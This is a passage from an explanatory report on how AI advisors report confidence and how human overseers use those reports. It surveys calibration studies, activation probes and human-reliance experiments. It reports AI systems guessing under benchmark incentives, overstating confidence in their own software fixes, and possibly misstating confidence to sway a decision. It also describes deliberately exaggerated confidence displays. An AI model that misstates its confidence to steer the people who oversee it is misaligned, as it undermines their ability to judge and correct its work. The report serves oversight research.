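Consistency could still be a useful sign of accuracy if accurate forecasters tend to be consistent. Paleka and colleagues compared the two for a range of models from 2024. The check most closely related to accuracy was whether P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) equaled P(*A* and *B*). On questions from forecasting websites, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so models that broke it more tended to be less accurate. For the simple check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions drawn from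 news articles. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models may simply be better at both tasks. They also note that a forecaster who always says 50% passes several of the checks.

Making a model's forecasts consistent does not reliably make them more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues found when they adjusted forecasts to remove contradictions. Yuan and colleagues tried several methods on GPT-5.1's forecasts. A language model with no special training removed every contradiction they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their own method, which learned partly from the outcomes of earlier questions and read the reasoning behind each forecast, removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the score by 9.3%. Without that reasoning, the improvement shrank to 2.7%.

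The easiest checks may already be losing their value. Most of the models tested in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two simple checks, although Yuan and colleagues still found many contradictions when they asked GPT-5.1 related questions separately. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalizing models for incoherence during training. This might make their forecasts more useful, but passing a check is weaker evidence of accuracy once developers train a model to pass it. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary look for new checks that the model is likely to fail. Their benchmark for long-range forecasts contains 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers can look for contradictions now and measure accuracy later.

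### Looking inside the advisor

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers only training methods that depend on behavior. Developers can also examine the advisor's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it produces an answer. They might train a probe, a simple program that estimates a probability from these numbers, and compare its estimate with the probability the advisor reports. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes two earlier findings that make this approach promising. Language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and researchers have found patterns in activations that track whether a statement is true, even without using labeled examples to find them.

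Developers who use a probe to read an advisor's beliefs from its internal activations must decide which pattern represents belief. If they train the probe on questions with known answers, it may detect either whether a statement is true or whether people would accept it, since the two agree on those questions. One method that needs no labels looks for a pattern that behaves like a probability, so that the values for a statement and its negation add up to 1, but a representation of what people believe could also satisfy that condition.

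A probe could still warn the board of a problem. If the advisor reports 0.95 but a probe with a good record on similar repairs reads 0.6, the board has reason to wait until someone investigates. Agreement between the two is less informative. With the third alloy, even a perfect probe would read 0.9, because the advisor is mistakenly 90% confident.

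## How well current AI systems report their confidence

Most current AI advisors run on language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The four main ways to get a confidence figure from such a model can give very different figures for the same answer.

### Four sources of a confidence figure

The first source is the model's token probabilities. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a developer can combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into a single figure. This measures confidence in particular words, so a model that divides its probability between "New York" and "NYC" may look less sure than it is. Models that reason at length before answering may look more sure than they are. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such a model has usually settled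 on an answer during its reasoning, which inflates the probabilities of the final tokens.

A developer can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, as Google DeepMind did when its AI rater judged each sentence 50 times. Repeated sampling takes more computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. A third option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "80%". The model generates that number as it generates any other text, so the number may not match the token probabilities.

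Hedging language, such as "possibly" or "I'm fairly sure", is the hardest source to interpret. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Chatbots may also hedge too rarely for their hedges to be useful. In a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses, so at least 89% of its wrong answers had no hedge.

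*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of expressing confidence as a number, using a small model, Llama 3 8B, on the general knowledge questions in TriviaQA. The table gives the expected calibration error and the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

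| Source of the figure | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Model's judgment of its own answer as true or false | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Token probabilities | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.11 | 0.82 |

The token probabilities were almost as badly calibrated as the stated numbers, but they were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A board that kept records could therefore correct the token probabilities to get useful reports. Correcting the stated numbers would achieve little, because the model gave nearly all its answers, right or wrong, a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

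### What post-training changed

Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported that language models "mostly" know what they know. They had a model answer a question and then judge whether its answer was true, and they used the probability it assigned to the token "true" as its confidence. They also tested whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. But in 2023 OpenAI reported that post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse.

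Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers turn it into a useful assistant, often by rewarding good answers. Pretraining encourages calibration because it uses a proper scoring rule. A model that gives a 90% probability to continuations that occur 70% of the time can improve its score by lowering that probability.

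A model can be calibrated about text and still state falsehoods with confidence. Suppose it has no information about someone's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is a reasonable distribution, but if the model picks a date from it and states it as fact, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a model is calibrated in their sense and there are many more ways to be wrong than right, its error rate when generating statements is at least about twice the error rate it would have when sorting an equal mix of valid and invalid statements. For birthdays it has never seen, the model could only guess which dates are valid, so its sorting error would be close to one half and nearly every date it generates is wrong.

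A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be a poor predictor of text. Post-training could teach it to give that answer only when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is better however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains errors. A model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

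Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering is then worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by answering, while one that is 40% sure loses 1.4 and should abstain. With a target of 0.9, the penalty rises to 9.

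This is equivalent to the board's action threshold. The board loses 1.5 times as much from a failed repair as it gains from a working one, and a penalty of 1.5 corresponds to a target of 0.6, which is the board's threshold.

An auditor can also use the rule to estimate a model's confidence without asking for a number. If the model answers a question when the target is 0.75 but abstains when the target is 0.9, it is acting as if its confidence lies between the two. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it answers exactly when its probability of being right is above the target. They propose adding targets to the main benchmarks, because developers have little reason to improve a model's score on a separate honesty test if doing so lowers its scores on those benchmarks.

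In a talk on the same work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala blames this kind of grading for the loss of calibration in post-training. But the argument explains guessing better than it explains high stated confidence. A model could guess and still report that it was only 30% sure, since the stated confidence doesn't affect a right-or-wrong grade. Something else may raise the stated confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite a finding by Jixuan Leng and others that reward models, which developers use to imitate human ratings during post-training, tend to give higher scores to answers that express high confidence.

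Developers can also reward abstention during training. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controls the balance between accuracy and abstention, so by setting it the developer effectively chooses an action threshold for every user.

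### Rewarding an honest number

Two groups have trained models to state calibrated confidence by making a proper scoring rule part of the reward. In the method of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, the model answers a question and then reports a confidence *q*. Its reward is ln *q* if the answer is right and ln(1 − *q*) if it is wrong. If the answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, the average reward is −0.67 for reporting 0.6 and −0.98 for reporting 0.9, so exaggerating confidence lowers the expected reward.

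The answer is already fixed when the model reports its confidence, so training affects only the reported confidence. If training also affected the answer, the logarithmic rule could encourage bad answers. Suppose the model also earned 1 point for a correct answer, and its best answer had a 0.3 chance of being correct. Giving that answer and honestly reporting a confidence of 0.3 would earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, where −0.61 is the average score from the logarithmic rule. The model could do better by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

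Damani and colleagues avoid the problem by using the Brier score, which allows them to train the answer and the number together. With *Y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*Y* − (*q* − *Y*)².

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, a model that reports *p* as its confidence scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. This score rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting the true probability.

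They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table compares their reward with the ordinary one, which depends only on whether the answer is right.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other datasets |
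|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Its calibration error on HotpotQA equaled its share of wrong answers, as it would if the model claimed certainty every time. That error had fallen from 0.53 to 0.37, probably because accuracy rose. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, the error grew.

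Adding the Brier score almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other datasets, the error was half the untrained model's but still large, at 0.21. A board with a threshold of 0.6 could not safely approve a repair rated at 0.8 if such ratings were typically 0.21 too high.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also got uneven results outside the training data. Training on TriviaQA reduced the model's calibration error on that dataset from 0.35 to 0.02. The error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but stayed at about 0.29 on common-sense questions, although the confidence figures became better at separating right answers from wrong ones on both kinds of question. A probe of the model's activations also had an error of 0.02 on TriviaQA, but its error was 0.21 on the medical questions and 0.48 on the common-sense ones.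 Developers who want to use probes to check an advisor's reports will have to test them on each new kind of question.

Both groups worked with models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The mathematics does not depend on size, but the experiments do not show how well the training would carry over from one subject to another in a larger model.

### Simple judgments and software repairs

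Larger models' confidence ratings distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well on simple tasks. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5, and each model did at least 10,000 trials per task.

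AUROC alone can mislead in such comparisons, because confidence ratings tend to separate right from wrong answers better when the task is easier. Servajean and Servajean therefore used a method from psychology. They first measured how well a model distinguished positive from negative sentences, a quantity called *d*′. A model that labels 84% of positive sentences and 16% of negative ones as positive has a *d*′ of about 2. They then calculated the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. The ratio of the second *d*′ to the first is 1 if the ratings reflect all the information behind the model's judgments, and lower if they reflect only some of it.

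The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. These are good results, but they measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that gave 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one would score perfectly and still be badly overconfident. Calibration can be much worse than separation. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors as high as 44%.

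Servajean and Servajean also told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. In most cases the models gave that answer less readily, and GPT-5 did so in every task. An overseer might therefore be able to influence how cautious an advisor is by telling it what is at stake.

Confidence seems to be much less informative for longer pieces of work. A small 2026 experiment on 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash tested confidence as a trigger for human review. Low confidence was a useful warning of errors in structured question answering but had little value on software engineering tasks. The exact figures may not generalize beyond these two models.

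*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in stronger models. The researchers gave three models 100 software problems, most of which required changes to several files. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
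|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple statistical correction reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so the corrected estimates must mostly lie close to the overall success rate of 35%. They would help an overseer almost as little as those of the advisor that always gives 0.5.

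Seeing more of the work did not clearly improve the models' estimates. Estimates made before the work began had a slightly higher AUROC for all three models, although the differences could be due to chance. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed.

Instructing the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat. In one case, the reviewer gave a short fix that later failed an 85% chance of being correct without this instruction. With it, the reviewer noticed that another part of the program would discard the new information, and gave the fix a 25% chance. An overseer who approved everything rated at 70% or more would have approved 72% of the failed solutions without the instruction and 45% with it.

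Comparing predictions from several models did little to catch errors. Before the work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. The models mostly predicted success on tasks that failed. When they reviewed finished work for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better calibrated. But higher accuracy alone would not make their confidence more informative. If GPT-5.2-Codex had solved 73% of the problems, its average estimate would have matched its success rate, but its estimates might still not have been lower on the problems it failed.

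### When doubt leads to a request for help

An advisor's well-founded doubt is useful for deference only if it changes what the advisor does. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested this by inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning just before it decided whether to answer a question or use a tool for help. The sentence was either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The preceding text was identical in both cases, so any difference in behavior came from the inserted sentence.

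The doubtful sentence made models use the tool more often than the confident one did, by a median of 20.6 percentage points across nine open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and two sets of questions. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

The changes had little to do with whether the models needed help. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change as appropriate if the model switched to the tool on a question it had got wrong alone, or switched to answering alone on one it had got right. The median share of appropriate changes was 42%, only about 2 percentage points better than choosing at random which decisions to change. Most changes were to using the tool, and the models could already answer most of the questions without it.

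When no sentence was inserted, the models used the tool slightly more often on questions they would otherwise get wrong, with a median difference of 5.6 points. Even when the tool was a free expert described as always right, they answered 19% to 96% of questions without it, depending mainly on the question set.

In this experiment, the researchers wrote the expressions of doubt, and the models turned to a tool instead of a person. A model might respond differently to doubts from its own reasoning. Still, the results suggest that developers should test confidence and deference separately. Training an advisor to report 0.4 when it has a 0.4 chance of being right does not ensure that it will hand those cases back to a person.

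### Questions without an answer key

All of these experiments used questions with known answers or software that could be tested. The best evidence about less familiar questions comes from training on one dataset and testing on another. An overseer could not have predicted from the TriviaQA results that the training would improve calibration on medical questions but not on common-sense ones. Researchers discovered this only by checking the answers, which an overseer could not do for a forecast about a dam lining. The experiments also gave the models no obvious reason to misstate their confidence to influence a decision.

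Another limitation of the training methods is that a scoring rule rewards honesty only about whether the grader will count an answer as correct. On TriviaQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer, so strictly speaking, their model learned to report the probability of enough overlap. This makes little difference for trivia, where the overlap usually shows whether the answer is right.

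Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest extending their method to other kinds of question by using an AI judge or a model of human preferences to determine which answers count as correct. For questions whose answers can't be checked, this would train the advisor to predict the judge's approval, the same problem as with the advisor that predicts the pressure gauge's reading instead of whether the repair worked.

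## What people do with an advisor's confidence reports

People may misread an advisor's confidence reports even if every report is calibrated. Let *f* be the probability the advisor reports and *r* the probability of success that the board believes after hearing it. The board's trust is calibrated if repairs to which it assigns a 0.8 chance of success work 80% of the time. The board compares *r*, not *f*, with its action threshold, so the argument for oversight depends on calibrated trust as well as calibrated reports.

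Suppose the board starts at 0.5 and moves only a quarter of the way toward each report. The honest advisor's 0.8 becomes 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.575, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so the board refuses every repair and misses the average gain of 1 per proposal. Another board might overreact to the same honest report and read 0.8 as 0.95. If a failed repair costs 36, that board loses as much as one that takes the exaggerating advisor at face value.

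The first board would do better with the exaggerating advisor. It would read a report of 0.95 as about 0.61 and approve the better half of the repairs.

### When exaggeration helps

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found this effect in real people. Participants chose between two answers to questions such as which period a painting came from, which city a photo showed or whether a comment was sarcastic. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice as a second mark, and could then move their own. Their pay rose with confidence in right answers and fell with confidence in wrong ones. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. Participants knew it was about 80% accurate. It was also roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

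People changed their response only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained one small neural network to predict when people would change it and another to predict by how much. They then looked for the distortion of the advisor's confidence that would give these simulated people the best final answers. If *c* is the log-odds of the honest confidence, the displayed confidence is

1 / (1 + e^−(α*c* + β)).

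With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the advisor's confidence unchanged. Raising β raises every figure and sets a minimum. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 0.6 becomes 0.80, 0.8 becomes 0.92, and no displayed confidence is below 0.73. The best fit had a large β, so participants saw no low-confidence advice.

The researchers then recruited 50 new people for each of four tasks and showed them either the honest or the exaggerated figures at random. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat of two tasks with British participants, it raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points overall, with gains of 8.5 points on the paintings and 1.7 on the cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the American and British results.

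Vodrahalli and colleagues also describe a simple case in which exaggeration helps. Suppose an overconfident person is right only 64% of the time when she feels 80% sure, and she follows advice only when the advisor's confidence exceeds her own by more than 10 percentage points. If the advisor honestly reports 75% confidence, she will ignore the advice, even though it is better than her own judgment. If the advisor claims 91%, she follows the advice and is right 75% of the time.

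### Who chooses the distortion?

These results complicate the case for honest reports, because calibration alone did not produce the best decisions. But whoever chooses how to distort the reports also influences which repairs the board approves. A board that moves its estimate a quarter of the way toward each report approves a repair only if the report is at least 0.9. Whoever decides which honest probabilities to display as 0.9 effectively sets the approval threshold, which the board was supposed to set itself. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

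The right distortion also depends on the reader and may change over time. The experiment gave participants no feedback on individual questions, so they could not discover that advice shown at 0.92 was right only 80% of the time. A board that keeps records would discover this and start discounting the reports, and the advisor would then have to exaggerate more to get the same effect. The board that reads 0.8 as 0.95 needs understated reports instead, so an advisor serving both boards would have to report different confidence levels for the same repair.

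An advisor can honestly adjust its reports to the reader by taking account of what she already believes about the case, which researchers call human-aligned calibration. Hullman and colleagues say that if she has relevant information that the model lacks, the ideal report would be calibrated given both her prediction and the AI's.

For example, suppose the advisor reports 0.8 for the better half of the repairs. The board's engineers favor half of these, and 95% of those work. They doubt the other half, and 65% of those work. The average is 0.8, so the reports are calibrated, but a board with a threshold of 0.9 refuses all of them. If the advisor had the engineers' opinions first, it could report 0.95 and 0.65, and the board would gain an average of 2 on each repair it approved.

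This kind of adjustment gives the board a more informative number without misleading it. But it doesn't change how much weight the board gives the number, so it would not fix the underreaction that Vodrahalli and colleagues exploited. It also becomes less useful as the advisor's lead over the engineers grows. If the engineers' opinions no longer help predict which repairs will work, the aligned report is the same as the ordinary one.

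### When people stop saying "I don't know"

In other experiments, people made the opposite error and trusted advice far too much. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. Participants could decline any question. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so participants who followed its advice could not simply be making sensible use of a reliable tool.

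The table shows how often they did so. In the versions with stakes, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing.

| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: repeat with prerecorded advice | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no stakes | 17% | 1% |
| 2: stakes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no stakes | 32% | 2% |
| 3: stakes, with a reminder at each question | 41% | 8% |
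| 4: advice shown automatically, no stakes | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, stakes | 39% | 7% |

Without stakes, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so the participants must have given up some answers they would have got right on their own. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

Under the 10-cent rule, a participant should answer only if she is more likely to be right than wrong, an action threshold of 0.5. In the last experiment, participants who saw the advice were right 14% of the time and declined 7% of the time, so they lost about 6.5 cents per question. Participants who didn't see it lost less than 1 cent. When advice was available, stakes made people ask for it less often and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI.

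Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way toward an advisor's opinion. The difference might arise because Vodrahalli and colleagues had participants commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while people in the film experiments could start from the AI's answer. Whatever the cause, a distortion designed for the people who judged paintings would have made the film results worse.

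The film experiments did not test whether a stated probability would have helped. A model that gave "green" a confidence of 0.1 might have left more people willing to say they didn't know. The advice was also wrong far more often than a useful advisor's would be. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people become just as reluctant to say they don't know when the AI is usually right.

### The same words in another language

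Verbal hedges are a poor substitute for numbers because even the same person interprets them differently in two languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three language pairs, which were English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

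Participants relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. The 2024 models that Rathi and colleagues tested hedged more in Japanese than in English, but participants also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese, which would weaken the protection that extra hedging should give. Participants relied even more on plain answers that didn't express any level of confidence than on strongly worded ones. An advisor that expresses doubt only when asked may therefore seem surer than one that claims to be certain.

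Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk that a person would rely on a wrong answer by multiplying how often strongly worded answers were wrong by how often people relied on them. On a set of exam questions, GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% in Japanese. Multiplying by the reliance rates gives a risk of about 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different questions. They also assume that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones.

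### When checking makes people surer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well overseers can check the advice of an AI they know is fallible, using hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In both studies, each question had two possible answers, and the AI answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In the first study, 192 people gave their own answer, questioned a chatbot and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the AI's 75%. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less toward the AI's answer than the others and were more accurate when the AI was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

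The second study gave people much more time and money. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research on each. The freelancers knew the AI was usually but not always right. After their research, they were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second group of recruits, who received an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this increase in confidence to confirmation bias, in which people give too much weight to evidence for what they already believe. An AI answer usually contains several true claims, and finding one of them online may make the conclusion seem better supported than it is.

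The freelancers got 74% of the questions right, or 73% if they also received AI-written research suggestions. They could have got 75% by accepting every answer without reading it. Ten people who did the research without AI got 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers, though ten people are too few to conclude much from.

The participants in these studies knew only that the AI was usually right, with no separate confidence figure for each answer. They were in much the same position as a board whose advisor reports the same confidence every time. Such a report doesn't help people decide which answers to doubt, and on average the participants' own research did not make up for this.

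### A number or an explanation

A separate probability for each answer may help people catch errors, but the evidence is mixed. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues that compared probabilities with explanations. In one, 100 people, split into five groups of 20, solved visual pattern puzzles. Those who saw the AI's probability caught 37.5% of its mistakes, compared with 16.2% for those who read an explanation written by a language model.

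These results give rough values for *a* and *b*, the rates at which people approve good and bad advice. People who read explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's correct answers and failed to correct 83.8% of its mistakes. Some of them may have rejected a mistake and then chosen another wrong answer, so *b* could be lower than 0.838. If *b* was 0.838, an observer could learn almost nothing from their acceptance about whether the AI was right. The corresponding figures for people who saw probabilities were 75.8% and 62.5%.

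The first version of the paper presented this as a "persuasion paradox". A revision posted in August 2026 under a new title reports that how well people caught mistakes did not differ significantly across the four kinds of AI support (p = .055). The groups were small. The probabilities were also uncalibrated model outputs, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to calibrated ones.

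Another of the experiments gave the opposite result. Eighty people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who read the language model's explanation got 72.5% right and caught 47.5% of its mistakes, while those who saw a probability got 47.0% right and caught 35.0%. SmarterArticles suggests that readers can compare an explanation of a logic question with the passage, whereas a verbal account of a visual pattern takes a lot of work to check.

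This seems plausible, though Cohen and colleagues caution that the model and the style of explanation also changed between the two experiments. If it is right, explanations are most useful when the overseer can check them, and on uncheckable questions they may only add confidence. In a third experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer to a visual puzzle raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made people more confident.

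### Sets of possible answers

When a question has many possible answers, conformal prediction can turn any model's output into a list with a stated chance of including the right one. Hullman and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which looks like this for an advisor that diagnoses faults:

1. Take 99 past faults with known causes that the developers did not use for training.
2. Score each fault by 1 minus the probability that the advisor gave to the true cause. A high score means that the cause surprised the advisor.
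3. Sort the scores. For a 90% guarantee, take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new fault, list every cause whose score is at or below the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.85, the list includes every cause with a probability of at least 0.15. An advisor that gives the pump 0.6, the valve 0.25, a pipe 0.1 and a seal 0.05 would list the pump and the valve.

The guarantee holds even if the advisor's probabilities are badly calibrated. If the new fault is statistically interchangeable with the 99 old ones, the score of its true cause is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

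But this guarantee is an average over many faults and many possible sets of past cases, so it doesn't apply to the particular list the board is reading. The lists could include the right cause for 95% of common faults and only 70% of rare ones. If one fault in five is rare, the average is still 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 90%. Hullman and colleagues say it is a mistake to describe the guarantee as personal to each patient, as researchers sometimes do. Some versions give a guarantee for each of several chosen groups, but they need more data.

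A list can also hide information that the board needs. In the original repair decision, the only possible outcomes are "works" and "fails". The honest advisor gives the outcome that occurs a probability of 0.8 in 80% of cases and 0.2 in the rest. A 90% guarantee therefore requires listing every outcome with a probability of at least 0.2, so every list contains both outcomes. The board learns nothing from such a list, even though the probabilities behind it are worth 1 per proposal. With a 75% guarantee, each list would contain only the likelier outcome, and the board could tell the two kinds of repair apart. Somebody has to choose the guarantee, and that choice can determine whether the board learns anything.

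There is little firm evidence about how much these sets improve decisions. Hullman and colleagues call their value "elusive", because a set does not show which of its members is most likely and people use it in different ways. In one image-labeling study, some participants chose an answer themselves and then checked whether it was in the set, while others considered only the answers in the set. Clinicians in another study said they would use sets to rule out dangerous conditions before choosing a treatment. That use is sensible because a doctor may not need to know the exact diagnosis to avoid a harmful drug.

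### Teaching people to use the reports

An institution could train the people who read confidence reports instead of distorting the reports. *The Confidence Game* (2026) describes a pilot by Doula and colleagues with 180 participants. An assistant signaled its uncertainty about each recommendation, and the participant either accepted the recommendation or paid to verify it. When participants got feedback on each item and were graded by a scoring rule, they verified more often and accepted about half as many wrong recommendations without verifying them. Doula and colleagues see the uncertainty report as a strategic signal, because people's response to it depends on the feedback and rewards that come with it. An advisor may therefore have reasons to adjust its reports to that response.

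The pilot suggests that, with feedback on each item, the underreacting board could learn to take 0.8 at face value, so nobody would need to show it 0.95 instead. But that feedback requires known answers. The board could practice on pump refits, though whether the habit would carry over to a forecast about a dam lining is as uncertain as whether the advisor's calibration would.

People may also dislike the messages that most help them decide well. In an experiment with 210 participants, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared kinds of message from an AI partner. People made some of their best decisions when the messages expressed uncertainty, but they rated those conversations among the least smooth. They rated conversations with generic messages the smoothest, and in those they approved nearly everything. A company that chose its advisor's style by customer satisfaction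 might therefore choose one that leads overseers to approve advice without scrutiny.

### From paid volunteers to expert boards

Most of these participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on questions that did not matter to them. An expert board has more knowledge, more time and responsibility for the results, so the effects may be larger or smaller for a board. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts or study how people adapt to an advisor over time. The well-paid freelancers in the second study by Recchia and colleagues are more like a board, and they gained nothing from the extra effort, but they were working outside their own fields.

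Most of the experiments also measured how often people got the right answer, which Hullman and colleagues consider a poor measure of a good decision. A doctor who tests for melanoma when psoriasis is more likely may be acting wisely, because missing a melanoma is much worse than missing psoriasis. A board would be right to refuse a repair with a 0.8 chance of success when failure costs 36, even though its refusal would be scored as wrong four times out of five.

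The experiments show that people do not automatically give a report the weight it deserves, and that they can err in either direction. They are weaker evidence for any particular number. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, cites a similar criticism of government policy, that rules requiring human oversight often assume reviewers have abilities that nobody has tested. The choice of which cases to send to reviewers can also be arbitrary. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic using eight versions of the instructions, all with an accuracy of about 68% to 70%. A rule that sent every answer scoring below 0.99 to a person would have flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers, depending on the version.

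An institution could test its board by showing it a hundred old proposals with the advisor's reports, mixing in some reports known to be badly wrong, and comparing how often the board approves the good and the bad ones. If the rates are similar, the board's approval is a formality.

A board overseeing a superhuman advisor would have a harder task than the participants in any of these experiments. The AI they worked with was wrong at least 10% of the time, and often much more. If an advisor were wrong once in a thousand cases, the board would nearly always be right to agree and would get little practice at noticing its errors. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people examined automated systems less closely as their trust grew.

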